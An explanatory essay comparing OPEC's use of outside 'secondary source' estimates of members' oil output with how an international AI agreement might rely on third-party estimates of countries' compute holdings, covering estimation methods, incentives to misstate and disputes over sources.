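# Third-party estimates in place of self-reports: OPEC's secondary sources and AI compute analysts

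## Why a treaty might use outside estimates instead of countries' own figures

International agreements often base duties, rights or voting weight on a measure of each country's activity, such as oil output, greenhouse gas emissions or merchant fleet size. Each government usually has the best information about its own figure, but it often stands to gain by misstating it. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of oil-producing states that limits its members' output, handles this problem by averaging estimates from outside firms and agencies. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could face the same problem with computing power, which developers need in large amounts to train and run advanced AI systems. Research groups already estimate how much of it exists, and a treaty could in principle use their figures much as OPEC uses those of its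 outside sources.

Oil producers had a dispute of this sort in November 2026. OPEC+, which joins OPEC to allied producers such as Russia, had planned to base its 2027 output limits on a review of how much oil each member could pump. The US consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton spent two years on the analysis, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that the preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, that Iraq and Kazakhstan both called their figures too low, and that the group put off its decision, possibly until June 2027. Hürriyet Daily News, citing Bloomberg, put the consultants' figure for Iraq at 5 million and Iraq's own at 5.2 million. Two days after the meeting, EconoTimes published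 *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). A quota of that size would exceed even the capacity that Iraq reportedly claims.

Iraq may still be right about its capacity. War has disrupted production around the Gulf, and Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, said before the meeting that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. But Iraq could sell more oil under a higher number, so the other members can't simply take its word.

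### Self-reports, third-party estimates and inspections

A self-report is a figure that a government or company states about itself. In July 2026, for example, China's industry ministry announced that the country's "intelligent computing capacity" had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. The official total had risen to 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

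A third-party estimate is a figure that an outside body works out from evidence it gathers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such estimates in its open database *AI Chip Sales*. It derives them mainly from chip companies' earnings commentary, analysts' figures and press reports. OPEC averages output estimates from outside firms and agencies, which it calls "secondary sources", and refers to the figures that members report themselves as "direct communication".

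Inspection means sending people with a right of entry to check a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this monitoring as a precedent for its draft AI treaty, along with the hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, a 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

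An analyst can read company accounts without the host state's consent, which an inspector needs. Inspection also tends to start from a self-report. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party must submit a register of its larger clusters of AI chips and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Inspectors can then compare it with the machines. Finding unregistered machines is a separate task, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checks on declared (self-reported) computing from the search for hidden data centres.

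Timing also limits inspection. Under the draft, the first register is due 120 days after the treaty takes effect. If a rule about computing power determines whether the treaty takes effect, there will be no registers or inspectors when that rule is applied, and states that never join will never have to submit registers or admit inspectors. The remaining sources are the figures governments choose to publish, the private assessments of intelligence agencies, and third-party estimates. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have trouble verifying what intelligence agencies find, which makes those assessments an awkward basis for a shared count.

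### What there is to count

Compute means computing power, usually measured by the number of operations chips can perform per second. AI chips are processors built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Their speeds differ so much that a simple count would be misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit equals one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

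Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers eight binary digits long) by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses theoretical peak speeds, and actual performance can differ.

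Scher and colleagues instead define the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The choice rarely matters when comparing chips, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles any chip's speed, but it matters a lot when converting a raw national total. China's 2,592 EFLOPS would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure counts 16-bit operations and about 1.3 million if it counts 8-bit ones. Xinhua does not give the format, so even an honest self-report can leave an outsider unsure by a factor of two.

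A country's compute holdings are the total AI computing power credited to it under a stated rule. The rule might assign chips by location, owner or user, so the same chips can count toward different countries' totals under different rules.

### Thresholds weighted by compute

A compute-weighted threshold is a rule that a treaty takes effect once the states that have ratified it (formally agreed to be bound) together hold a set share of world compute. It is meant to keep the treaty from binding a few cautious states while the main holders of compute carry on outside it. A training limit, by contrast, caps the computation used to train a single AI model. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations.

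Weighted thresholds already exist for quantities other than compute. Article 21 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty, required at least 55 parties accounting for an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions to join before the treaty took effect. States reported these emissions themselves, and the treaty used the latest figures they had submitted under the parent climate convention by the day they adopted the agreement. That cut-off stopped states from later changing their weight by restating their emissions. AI has no parent treaty under which states already report their compute, so a drafter could not simply copy this method.

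The Ballast Water Management Convention, which regulates the water that ships carry for stability, is closer to the OPEC model. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 30 states with 35 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, and a private firm, IHS Maritime & Trade, supplied the tonnage figures. Late in 2015, after Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified, the total was so close to the threshold that the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, asked for a complete verification (IMO 2015). Early the next year, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* reported that the 47 ratifying states had at most 34.56 per cent, so the convention could not yet enter into force.

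To see how misstatements would affect such a count, suppose three states hold all the world's compute: A has 5 million H100-equivalents, B has 3.5 million and C has 1.5 million. A treaty takes effect when its ratifiers hold at least two thirds of the total. A and C ratify, but B does not.

| Figures in the count | A (millions) | B (millions) | C (millions) | Share of A and C | Treaty in force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
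| All true | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 65.0% | No |
| C overstates by 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 66.7% | Yes |
| B understates by 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 68.4% | Yes |
| B overstates by 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 61.9% | No |

B affects the result even if it doesn't ratify, because its compute is part of the world total. If the ratifiers hold R and everyone else holds N, the ratifiers' share is R / (R + N). A small false addition to R raises the share in proportion to N, and a small false addition to N lowers it in proportion to R. Near a two-thirds threshold, R is about twice N, so an outsider's misstatement moves the share about twice as far as an equal one by a ratifier. States outside the treaty therefore have the most leverage over the count, although they have promised nothing and no treaty body can question them.

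### Reasons to misstate

*OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018) explains that an OPEC member may overstate its oil output to claim a larger quota, or understate it to hide production above its quota. Presumably members are more tempted to overstate while ministers are negotiating quotas, and to understate once the quotas take effect. A country caught exceeding its limit may have to make up for it with later cuts. In July 2024, FactSet notes, OPEC published such compensation plans for the first time, for Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia.

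When Mollet and Al Muhanna were writing, many OPEC members sent the organisation no production data, and some of the official figures looked odd. Iraq's oil ministry had reported 4.36 million barrels a day for every month since September 2017, apart from a change of 2,000 barrels in one December. Oil output varies more than that, and the two researchers saw strong signs of manipulation. They also found that outside estimators increasingly took Saudi Arabia's self-reported figures at face value, though their own institute is in Riyadh. Other countries have reason to check a figure when the country reporting it has an incentive to misstate it, even though the figure may be accurate.

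A state facing a compute threshold would also have reasons to overstate its compute. Because more compute gives a state more weight, a ratifier could inflate its holdings to make its signature look decisive and ask for concessions in return. A state that opposed the treaty could inflate its holdings to keep the ratifiers below the threshold, as B does in the last row of the table. If a later agreement allocated future compute in proportion to current holdings, each state would want a high starting figure, for the same reason that Iraq wants a high capacity figure now.

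The reasons to understate are at least as strong, since the treaty can regulate the compute that a state declares. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, must be in a declared, monitored facility, and no chip may be moved without 14 days' notice and approval. A government might also want to keep military computing secret, or worry about how rivals would use the information it declares. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information if states carry it out without enough restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to get around verification, and a false declaration would be one of the cheaper ways to do so.

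A state can have reasons both to overstate and to understate a number if that number sets its weight and its burdens. Shipping offers a small precedent. The IMO uses fleet tonnage both to count ratifications and to work out members' financial contributions, and the contribution figures rest partly on numbers that members supply. When the ratification count for the ballast water convention depended on a fraction of a percentage point, the IMO did not use the contribution figures for it.

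Governments may also misstate compute without meaning to. Private companies own many of the chips, so a ministry has to ask them for their figures, and the national total can be wrong if a company has reason to hide or exaggerate what it owns.

### The argument from OPEC to AI

The case for borrowing OPEC's practice is an argument by analogy. OPEC's members distrust each other's figures and still manage to run a quota system on outside estimates, so parties to an AI treaty could do likewise with compute. Six premises lie underneath it:

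1. States' self-reports are not reliable enough to decide the matter, because the states have something to gain by misstating them.
2. Outsiders can observe enough to produce a figure of their own without the state's cooperation.
3. Everyone counts the same quantity, with the same unit and the same rule for assigning it to a country.
4. The errors in the estimates are small next to the decision that depends on them. An error of a few per cent is harmless when the ratifiers hold 90 per cent of world compute and the threshold is two thirds, and it may settle the outcome when they hold 65.
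5. The estimators are independent of each other, so that averaging several of them cancels mistakes instead of repeating a shared one.
6. The parties accept the estimators and go on accepting them when a figure goes against their interests. Iraq's objection in November 2026 is a reminder that they may not.

One of these premises could fail even if the others hold. Countries might reject accurate estimates, or all accept estimates that are too rough to settle a close count. Some premises may not fully hold even for oil, which would make OPEC a weaker precedent than it first appears. The following sections examine whether the premises hold, starting with how the oil estimates are produced.

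## How OPEC's secondary sources estimate oil output

OPEC's members first agreed to limit their crude output in March 1982, according to Reuters columnist John Kemp. To enforce the limits, they had to know how much each member was pumping, and they argued over the figures. Indiatimes (2012) described OPEC's reliance on outside estimates as a legacy of those disputes. Exactly when the practice began is unclear. Platts, one of the firms whose figures OPEC came to use, has published monthly estimates since 1988. By 2012, OPEC had not published its members' own figures for more than a decade, so it was probably relying on outside estimates by about 2000.

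In April 2012 OPEC resumed publishing members' own figures alongside the outside estimates, and the two differed widely. Members reported a total of 32.11 million barrels a day for February, almost 1 million more than the secondary sources estimated. Iran told OPEC that its March output had held steady at 3.76 million, while the outside estimate was 3.35 million and falling as sanctions tightened. Venezuela reported 2.82 million against an outside estimate of 2.38 million. Quotas don't obviously explain these gaps. Iran had reason to show that sanctions weren't working, and Venezuela's government had long insisted that its oil industry had recovered from a strike in 2002 and 2003. Samuel Ciszuk, a consultant at KBC Energy Economics, was surprised that OPEC published the members' figures, since doing so would "highlight uncomfortable truths for some of the member-countries".

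OPEC still publishes both estimates from secondary sources and figures its members report through "direct communication". The March issue of OPEC's *Monthly Oil Market Report* (2026) has a table for each but includes very little about method. A note under the outside estimates refers to "available secondary sources to date", but the table doesn't name the sources or explain how OPEC combines them. Argus' *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026), a news item from one of the firms that OPEC uses, describes the result as an average. OPEC also revises this average. In February, the average for OPEC+ output in January was 42.448 million barrels a day, and a month later OPEC lowered that figure by 172,000, to 42.276 million.

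The main source on the secondary sources' methods is a 2018 study by Mollet and Al Muhanna, who knew of no earlier paper on the subject. They interviewed the secondary sources and collected written material from them, but don't state how many people they spoke to. This kind of study can describe how estimators say they work, but it can't measure how accurate their estimates are. At the time, OPEC used six sources: the price-reporting agencies Platts and Argus, the news firm Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly oil-importing countries. OPEC has since changed the list and tracking technology has advanced, so parts of the study are out of date.

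### Working backwards from where the oil goes

Oil companies and ministries know what comes out of their wells and mostly keep it to themselves. Outsiders therefore work backwards. A barrel pumped this month either leaves the country, goes into a domestic refinery or power station, or sits in a tank, which gives a simple sum:

output = exports + domestic use + rise in stocks

If stocks fall, the last term is negative, because some of the oil that the country exported or burned was produced in an earlier month. The method suits OPEC well because its members all have coasts and ship most of their oil by tanker, so much of what they produce passes through a few ports where outsiders can see it.

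Here is the sum for an imaginary member over a 30-day month.

| Component | Evidence | Barrels in the month | Barrels a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exports | 24 very large crude carriers with 2 million barrels each, and 12 Suezmax tankers with 1 million each | 60 million | 2,000,000 |
| Refineries | Normal running, no shutdowns | 15 million | 500,000 |
| Power stations | Usual amount for the season | 6 million | 200,000 |
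| Rise in stocks | Satellite images of storage tanks | 3 million | 100,000 |
| Output | | 84 million | 2,800,000 |

Suppose these figures are true and an estimator gets three of them slightly wrong. Missing one very large tanker lowers the total by 67,000 barrels a day. Assuming that power stations burned half as much as they did and ignoring the rise in stocks each lower it by another 100,000. The estimate is then 2.53 million, nearly 10 per cent too low. If this country had a quota of 2.6 million, it would appear to be complying while pumping 200,000 barrels a day too much.

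### Counting tankers

Estimators try to get a terminal's loading programme, the schedule of cargoes it expects to load that month. They ask port and shipping contacts which tankers left and how large the cargoes were, and compare the answers with tanker-tracking data. Platts told the two researchers that it also checks statements from oil companies and ministries against tracking data.

Tanker tracking relies on the automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that international rules require ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to carry on international voyages. It broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. The crew can also enter the draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water and is greater when a tanker is full. Tracking firms combine these signals with port records and bills of lading (receipts for cargo), as Kemp explains, and use a model to turn ship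 movements into barrels, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

Tanker-tracking data can be missing or wrong. Crews switch transponders off, for instance to evade sanctions, and some waters have no receiver in range. In 2018, tracking a tanker out of Iran generally depended on receivers on the Arab side of the Gulf. Some crews don't update the reported draught after loading, so a full tanker looks empty, or they list a waypoint such as Suez as their destination.

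AIS data don't include cargo volume either, so data firms typically assumed a standard cargo for each class of ship, such as 2 million barrels for a very large crude carrier and 1 million for a Suezmax. They assumed either 600,000 or 650,000 barrels for the smaller Aframax, a choice that changes the estimate for those ships by about 8 per cent. A tanker may also load in two countries on one voyage, and the tracker has to guess how much oil came from each.

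Mollet and Al Muhanna concluded that tracking was a useful check on other evidence but too patchy to replace it, and they expected tracking to improve. It is hard to establish whether it has, because nobody outside the producing countries has true figures to test it against. The war in the Gulf has at least shown how tracking performs in wartime. The oil analyst Rory Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, infers Middle Eastern output from visible movements of oil. By this measure, output briefly returned to roughly its pre-war level in late October, then dropped to 3 to 4 million barrels a day below that level after fewer tankers appeared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf.

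Much of that drop may not be real. Tankers were crossing the strait with their transponders off, and unidentified ships were transferring oil at sea in the Gulf of Oman. Johnston warned that some of the missing oil would probably turn up later in the data, and so treats the latest shortfall as an upper limit. Late discoveries complicate a monthly count. In 2018 the secondary sources typically published by the end of the first week of the following month, so any cargo that trackers find later can only be added as a revision.

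Wartime is an unusually hard test of tracking, which presumably works better when crews have no reason to hide. But crews evading sanctions and governments exceeding their quotas also have reason to hide in peacetime. The oil that trackers are most likely to miss is therefore often what matters most to the other members.

### Oil that stays in the country

For most members, domestic use of crude consists of deliveries to refineries. Refineries tend to run at a steady rate, so estimators assume the rate has not changed unless they hear of an accident or a maintenance shutdown.

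The crude that power stations burn is harder to estimate. When Mollet and Al Muhanna wrote, Saudi Arabia burned between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels a day to generate electricity, with the peak in high summer, when people run their air conditioners. Saudi Arabia reports the amount to the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), a database of governments' own oil statistics, but JODI publishes it about two months late, so estimators fill the gap with past trends. Kemp points out that the trend was changing because Saudi Arabia was building gas-fired power stations to replace some of this oil. Iraq burned 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day and did not release the figures.

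Stocks are even harder to estimate. Many large oil tanks have a lid that floats on the oil, so the tank wall casts a longer shadow across the lid as the level drops. Satellite firms measure this shadow to calculate the volume of oil. Clouds can delay the images, and the method doesn't work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage. In 2018, the IEA's published definition of output generally left out stock changes and counted exports plus local consumption. Such an estimate measures how much oil a country supplied, which can differ a lot from how much it pumped.

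### Officials, traders and reporters

Estimators also ask people for information. Officials at national oil companies and ministries occasionally pass on a figure for output at the wells. More often they give a hint, such as "a bit more than last month", an example from Energy Intelligence. Several of the sources claimed to have contacts inside the foreign companies that are partners in oilfields in Nigeria, Angola, Libya and Algeria. EIA analysts could draw on US embassies, but admitted they had trouble with Iran and Venezuela, whose governments were on bad terms with Washington. Many estimators also consulted one another before publishing.

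A tip from a ministry official is a self-report that reaches OPEC indirectly. The estimator may have good reason to trust the tip, or may have checked it against shipping data. But because the contacts are confidential, readers of the average can't tell how much of it relies on such tips. OPEC's report lists third-party estimates and self-reports in separate tables, but the difference between them is less clear in practice.

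The estimators also watch newsworthy countries more closely. Platts, Argus and Energy Intelligence work much as newsrooms do, and all three stressed how well they covered Iraq, Venezuela and Libya, which were in the news. Estimates for Qatar, which was then still in OPEC but not in the news, usually showed flat output and missed occasional falls when production shut down.

### How far the estimates agreed

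All six sources used much the same method, yet in 2016 their monthly estimates of OPEC's total output differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, or roughly 4.5 per cent of the about 33.3 million barrels a day that members produced that year. Mollet and Al Muhanna found no differences in method large enough to explain the gap. A source with better contacts in a particular country might have a better figure for it, but they could not confirm this.

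They found that none of the data can be verified. Kemp writes the same about output at the wells, which only the producing countries know. Nobody can therefore attach a proper margin of error to the estimates. The range between the highest and lowest figures shows how much the estimators disagree, but all six could be too low. Members' own figures are a poor check on the estimates. Iraq, for example, reported an almost constant 4.36 million barrels a day in 2017 and 2018. Many of the sources still considered their estimates for Iraq reliable because they trusted the port data from Basra and from Ceyhan in Turkey, even though Kurdish authorities controlled some of the fields and exported oil by truck.

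No one audited the work either. Platts and Argus follow international principles when they assess oil prices, but in 2018 these did not cover output estimates. Even so, the estimates looked official once OPEC had averaged them. BP's annual statistical review, a standard reference on energy, took its output figures for OPEC members from OPEC, and other publications cited those figures as if they were direct measurements.

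Mollet and Al Muhanna still thought that OPEC had no obviously better option, and for 2018 they were probably right. Many members sent OPEC nothing, and the figures that governments gave to JODI arrived too late to show the current state of the market. This gives only limited support for borrowing OPEC's practice, because OPEC's experience shows that governments can work with estimates of unknown accuracy, not that the estimates are accurate.

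### The condensate problem

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of crude oil, not from secrecy. OPEC's limits apply to crude but exclude condensate, a very light liquid hydrocarbon that is usually a by-product of natural gas. The boundary between condensate and the lightest crude is partly a matter of convention. The EIA's definition of crude includes condensate that producers mix into the crude stream after separating it from gas.

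Two large Nigerian fields, Agbami and Akpo, produce liquid that can be classed as either crude oil or condensate. The IEA began counting it as condensate in 2016, while Energy Intelligence kept including it in Nigeria's monthly total. Their figures for Nigeria could therefore differ even if both had perfect information about the fields.

Averaging doesn't correct for sources that define crude differently. If three of six sources count a field's 200,000 barrels a day as crude and the other three don't, the average includes 100,000 barrels a day from that field, which is wrong under both definitions. An average of compute estimates would have the same problem if some analysts assigned a chip to the country where it is located and others to its owner's country.

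Blending makes the problem worse, because many producers mix condensate into the crude they export. A tracker who sees a tanker leave will generally count the whole cargo as crude. In the imaginary country above, one Suezmax full of condensate would add 33,000 barrels a day to apparent output. A similar problem arises with Venezuela, which thins its extra-heavy Orinoco crude with lighter liquids, usually imported naphtha, and exports the mixture.

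How a field is classified matters more now than it did in 1982. OPEC's output of natural gas liquids, a category that includes condensate, rose from 1 million barrels a day in 1980 to 5.8 million in 2016, according to Kemp. In January 2026 members produced about 6 million barrels a day of these and other non-crude liquids and about 28.5 million of crude, by OPEC's preliminary figures. A member near its limit would gain, without falsifying any measurements, from having a doubtful field classed as condensate.

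### Members' figures and outside estimates in 2026

The tables OPEC published in March 2026 show how the two kinds of figure compared in February, just before the war disrupted Gulf exports. The figures below are in thousands of barrels a day.

| Member | Secondary sources | Direct communication | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 10,110 | 10,111 | +1 |
| Iraq | 4,188 | 4,140 | −48 |
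| Kuwait | 2,582 | 2,580 | −2 |
| Nigeria | 1,460 | 1,314 | −146 |
| Venezuela | 903 | 1,021 | +118 |

Iran and Gabon reported nothing, and neither had supplied figures for 2024 or 2025, so OPEC could not give a total for direct communication. The energy analyst Mitch Jennings (2024) notes in *Cheating in OPEC* that each country also decides how to compile its own report. A difference between the columns may therefore come from a different way of counting, a false statement or a poor estimate.

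A disagreement about whether Nigeria's Agbami and Akpo fields produce crude or condensate should create a fairly steady gap between Nigeria's figures and the outside estimate, since the type of oil a field produces doesn't change from month to month. But the gap grew from only 29,000 barrels a day in January to 146,000 in February, because Nigeria reported a steep fall in output while the outside estimate barely moved. Condensate can't explain so sudden a change. Nigeria may have had an outage that the outside sources missed, or its first figure for February may have been too low.

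Iraq's gap has moved in the opposite direction. In the second quarter of 2025 its own figure was 325,000 barrels a day below the outside estimate, and by February 2026 the difference had shrunk to 48,000. Over that time Iraq's main concern appears to have shifted from its past overproduction to its bid for a higher quota, which could explain the narrowing. Better record-keeping could also explain it, and the tables can't distinguish between the two.

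The secondary-source estimates for Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are suspiciously close to the countries' own figures. Estimators once differed by up to 1.5 million barrels a day over OPEC's total, so they are unlikely to have come within 1,000 of the Saudi figure by observation alone. The two Saudi series were also within 15,000 barrels a day of each other in December and January. The sources probably rely on what Saudi officials tell them. Energy Intelligence generally accepted the kingdom's earlier JODI reports and used them as a benchmark for its new estimates. Close agreement between the columns is therefore not proof that outsiders have confirmed a self-report, since they may have copied it.

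Whether OPEC appears to be meeting its quota can also depend on which figures are used. Jennings calculated that from January to October 2024, OPEC's output averaged 285,000 barrels a day below its quota according to members' reports, but 206,000 above it according to the secondary sources. Relative to output, the estimates for the United Arab Emirates were further apart. The country exceeded its quota by 17,000 barrels a day according to its own figures, 30,000 according to the secondary sources, and 323,000 according to the IEA, which OPEC had by then dropped as a secondary source.

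### Saudi production and Saudi supply

According to a footnote, the Saudi figure in that table, 10.111 million barrels a day, is the kingdom's "supply to the market" in February, and its production was 10.882 million. Supply to market usually means exports plus the crude that domestic refineries and power stations use, but not oil that goes into storage, according to Reuters' *OPEC confirms big Saudi oil production hike ahead of Iran war* (2026). Saudi Arabia had raised output in case a US strike on Iran disrupted supplies. If all of the difference went into storage, it came to nearly 22 million barrels that month.

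Supply to market is the sum that estimators use for output, without the stock term. In February, Saudi supply stayed close to the country's quota while production was well above it. OPEC's agreements have always limited production, so on a literal reading Saudi Arabia exceeded its limit.

A sensible argument for the softer reading is that oil in a Saudi tank isn't yet competing with anyone else's oil, and it will count as supply in whichever month the kingdom sells or burns it. Kemp had already suggested that OPEC limit exports instead of output, since exports are easier for outsiders to observe and matter more to the market. But Kemp was proposing that members agree on a new rule, whereas using supply to judge a limit on production changes the rule without an agreement. It also favours countries with a lot of storage.

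Supply can also exceed production when a country sells oil from storage. *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)* (Johnston, 2026) puts Saudi Arabia's declared production in April 2026, during the war, at 6.316 million barrels a day. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put the country's supply at 6.98 million. OPEC's secondary sources had about 6.77 million, judging by the fall since February that the blog Peak Oil Barrel (2026) took from OPEC's tables. These outside figures are 11 and 7 per cent higher than declared production. Sales from storage would produce this pattern, but the estimates may also be wrong, because tankers were so hard to track that month.

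In August, Saudi production fell by almost 1.9 million barrels a day to 6.238 million, its lowest monthly level since 1990. OPEC disclosed the drop in a footnote. But the secondary sources estimated that output from OPEC+ countries with quotas rose by 627,000 barrels a day, mostly because of Iraq. Their Saudi estimate presumably fell much less than Saudi production did, if it fell at all.

By October Saudi Arabia was again producing more than it supplied to the market. *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it declared production of 10.563 million barrels a day. *OPEC：沙特10月原油产量环比增加118.2万桶/日 至919.4万桶/日* (Eastmoney, 2026) gives its supply to market as 9.203 million and the secondary sources' estimate as 9.194 million. The outside estimate was 9,000 barrels a day below declared supply and almost 1.4 million below declared production.

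With a gap that large, comparing one month's production with another month's supply can mislead. Johnston calculated that OPEC+ producers with quotas were supplying 1.1 million barrels a day less in October than in February, and added that Saudi Arabia's declared production closes that shortfall. It does so only if Saudi production is used for October and Saudi supply for February. Using Saudi production for both months leaves the group about 500,000 barrels a day short.

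## Who chooses OPEC's sources, and what happens when members object

The outside estimate for each country depends partly on which firms' figures OPEC averages, and OPEC's members choose those firms and can drop them. The argument from OPEC to AI assumes that the parties keep accepting the estimators even when a figure hurts them. OPEC's record on this is mixed. Its members have tolerated outside estimates of their monthly output for decades, but since 2022 they have removed both government-backed agencies from the list, and in November 2026 a dispute over capacity delayed the next year's quotas.

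### Who controls the list

OPEC+ uses the average of the secondary sources' estimates to judge whether countries are keeping to their quotas, and OPEC publishes it in its monthly report. A technical committee of OPEC+ delegates stopped using the IEA to assess compliance on 30 March 2022, according to S&P Global (2022), and OPEC's ministers voted the next day to drop it from the monthly report. In February 2025 the Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee, a group of OPEC+ ministers who review members' output, changed the list of sources. The committee evidently has more freedom over this list than over output policy. Argus' *Opec+ JMMC sees no need to expedite return of output* notes that it can only recommend output policy, which full meetings of OPEC+ decide.

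Everyone who takes these decisions represents a country whose output the sources estimate. The OPEC Secretariat, which analysed the sources before the 2025 change, works for the same countries.

Rivalry among members gives some protection against a biased choice of sources, because they want different things from the estimates. A country pumping above its quota would like a source that misses some of its cargoes, but its rivals lose money when it sells too much and want those cargoes counted. The 2025 decision was unanimous, according to the oil-industry newsletter MEES, so no single country seems to have forced it on the others. But rivalry gives little protection when the members share an interest, such as making their total output look low or getting rid of a critic they all dislike.

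### The IEA's removal in 2022

OPEC replaced the IEA with two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. The announcement quoted by MEES gave no reason, so the reasons reported come from people who spoke anonymously. Delegates told S&P Global that a bias against fossil fuels had tainted the agency's data. They pointed to its "net-zero roadmap", which said that investment in new oil production should stop if the world is to contain climate change. They also resented Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, for urging OPEC+ to pump more oil and bring prices down.

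Argus' *Opec mulls removing IEA as secondary source* (2022) also reports a more technical complaint. A person familiar with the discussions said that the IEA kept changing its recent reports and that its figures strayed too far from those of other respected agencies. The example was the IEA's large revision in February 2022 to its current and historical oil demand figures.

That example is weak. OPEC was averaging the IEA's estimates of members' output, and an error in the agency's estimate of world oil demand doesn't show that those output estimates were wrong. The IEA had also warned, weeks before the revision, that the changes it observed in oil stocks no longer matched the changes it calculated. Revising the demand estimate is one honest response to such a mismatch.

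The charge that the IEA's estimates strayed from those of other agencies does bear on output, but it is hard to interpret when nobody can verify the true figure. An estimate may stand apart because the estimator made a mistake or because they were the first to notice hidden production. If members remove outliers, the remaining estimators have a reason to keep their figures close together, which would not be difficult, since many of them already consulted one another before publishing.

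Removing one source can noticeably change a country's record. From January to October 2024, the IEA's figures put the United Arab Emirates 323,000 barrels a day above its quota, while the average of OPEC's seven secondary sources put it 30,000 above. If OPEC had kept the IEA as an eighth source and taken a simple average, the excess would have been

(7 × 30,000 + 323,000) / 8 ≈ 67,000 barrels a day.

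Leaving out the IEA therefore more than halved the country's measured excess. In general, dropping a source whose estimate is *d* above the average of the others lowers the overall average by *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of sources before the change. The IEA may have been wrong about the Emirates, in which case dropping it made OPEC's average more accurate.

The IEA responded by making its monthly OPEC+ production figures free to the public. OPEC's members could still decide which numbers counted towards compliance, but anyone could compare those numbers with the IEA's.

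### The US agency's removal in 2025

On 3 February 2025 the ministerial committee replaced Rystad and the US government's EIA with three data firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The official statement attributed the change only to "thorough analysis" by the Secretariat (Shana, *OPEC*, 2025). Finance Middle East reported that an OPEC+ source blamed problems with the EIA's communication and denied any political motive.

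The timing invited suspicion because Donald Trump had returned to the White House two weeks earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025) recounts that he had already called on OPEC to release more oil to bring down prices. But his complaint was about prices, not the EIA's statistics, and a quarrel with Washington doesn't explain why the committee also dropped Rystad, a private consultancy that OPEC had added less than three years before. Kpler is best known for tracking tankers, so the new list may well have given OPEC better information than the old one.

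The 2022 decision looks at least partly like punishment, because delegates cited the IEA's climate policy and its director's remarks. The 2025 decision could be either punishment or a routine update. OPEC could have made both decisions easier to judge by publishing a comparison of the sources' performance. Without true output figures, however, the comparison could only have shown which sources disagreed with each other.

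After the two changes, the list had eight sources, all commercial: Argus, Wood Mackenzie, Platts, IHS Markit, Energy Intelligence and the three newcomers. Platts and IHS Markit both belong to S&P Global. All of these businesses sell information to the oil industry, and a place on OPEC's list is presumably good for their reputation. They also know that the IEA was dropped from it. There is no evidence that any of them has adjusted an estimate to please a producer, but readers of the average can't rule it out.

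### Iraq's double count

A member can dispute its own figure without trying to change the list of sources. Iraq did so around OPEC's November 2016 deal to cut output from the start of 2017. OPEC had exempted Iraq from every cut since July 1990 because of its wars and the sanctions against it, and Iraq wanted the exemption to continue. Al-Khayat and Hickin (2017) describe the dispute on a blog run by S&P Global, whose Platts survey was one of the six secondary sources, so they had some stake in whose numbers looked more accurate.

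By their account, Iraq inflated its published output so that it could agree to a cut without pumping less. Its official figure for October 2016 was about 4.75 million barrels a day, 189,000 more than the secondary sources estimated. The excess came from counting the Bai Hassan field and part of the Kirkuk field twice. The Kurdistan Regional Government had taken these over in late 2014, but Iraq's state-owned North Oil Company still included them in its total. The oil ministry, which in 2016 had begun counting Kurdish production as Iraqi, then added them again as part of the Kurdish total. Together they produced 275,000 barrels a day.

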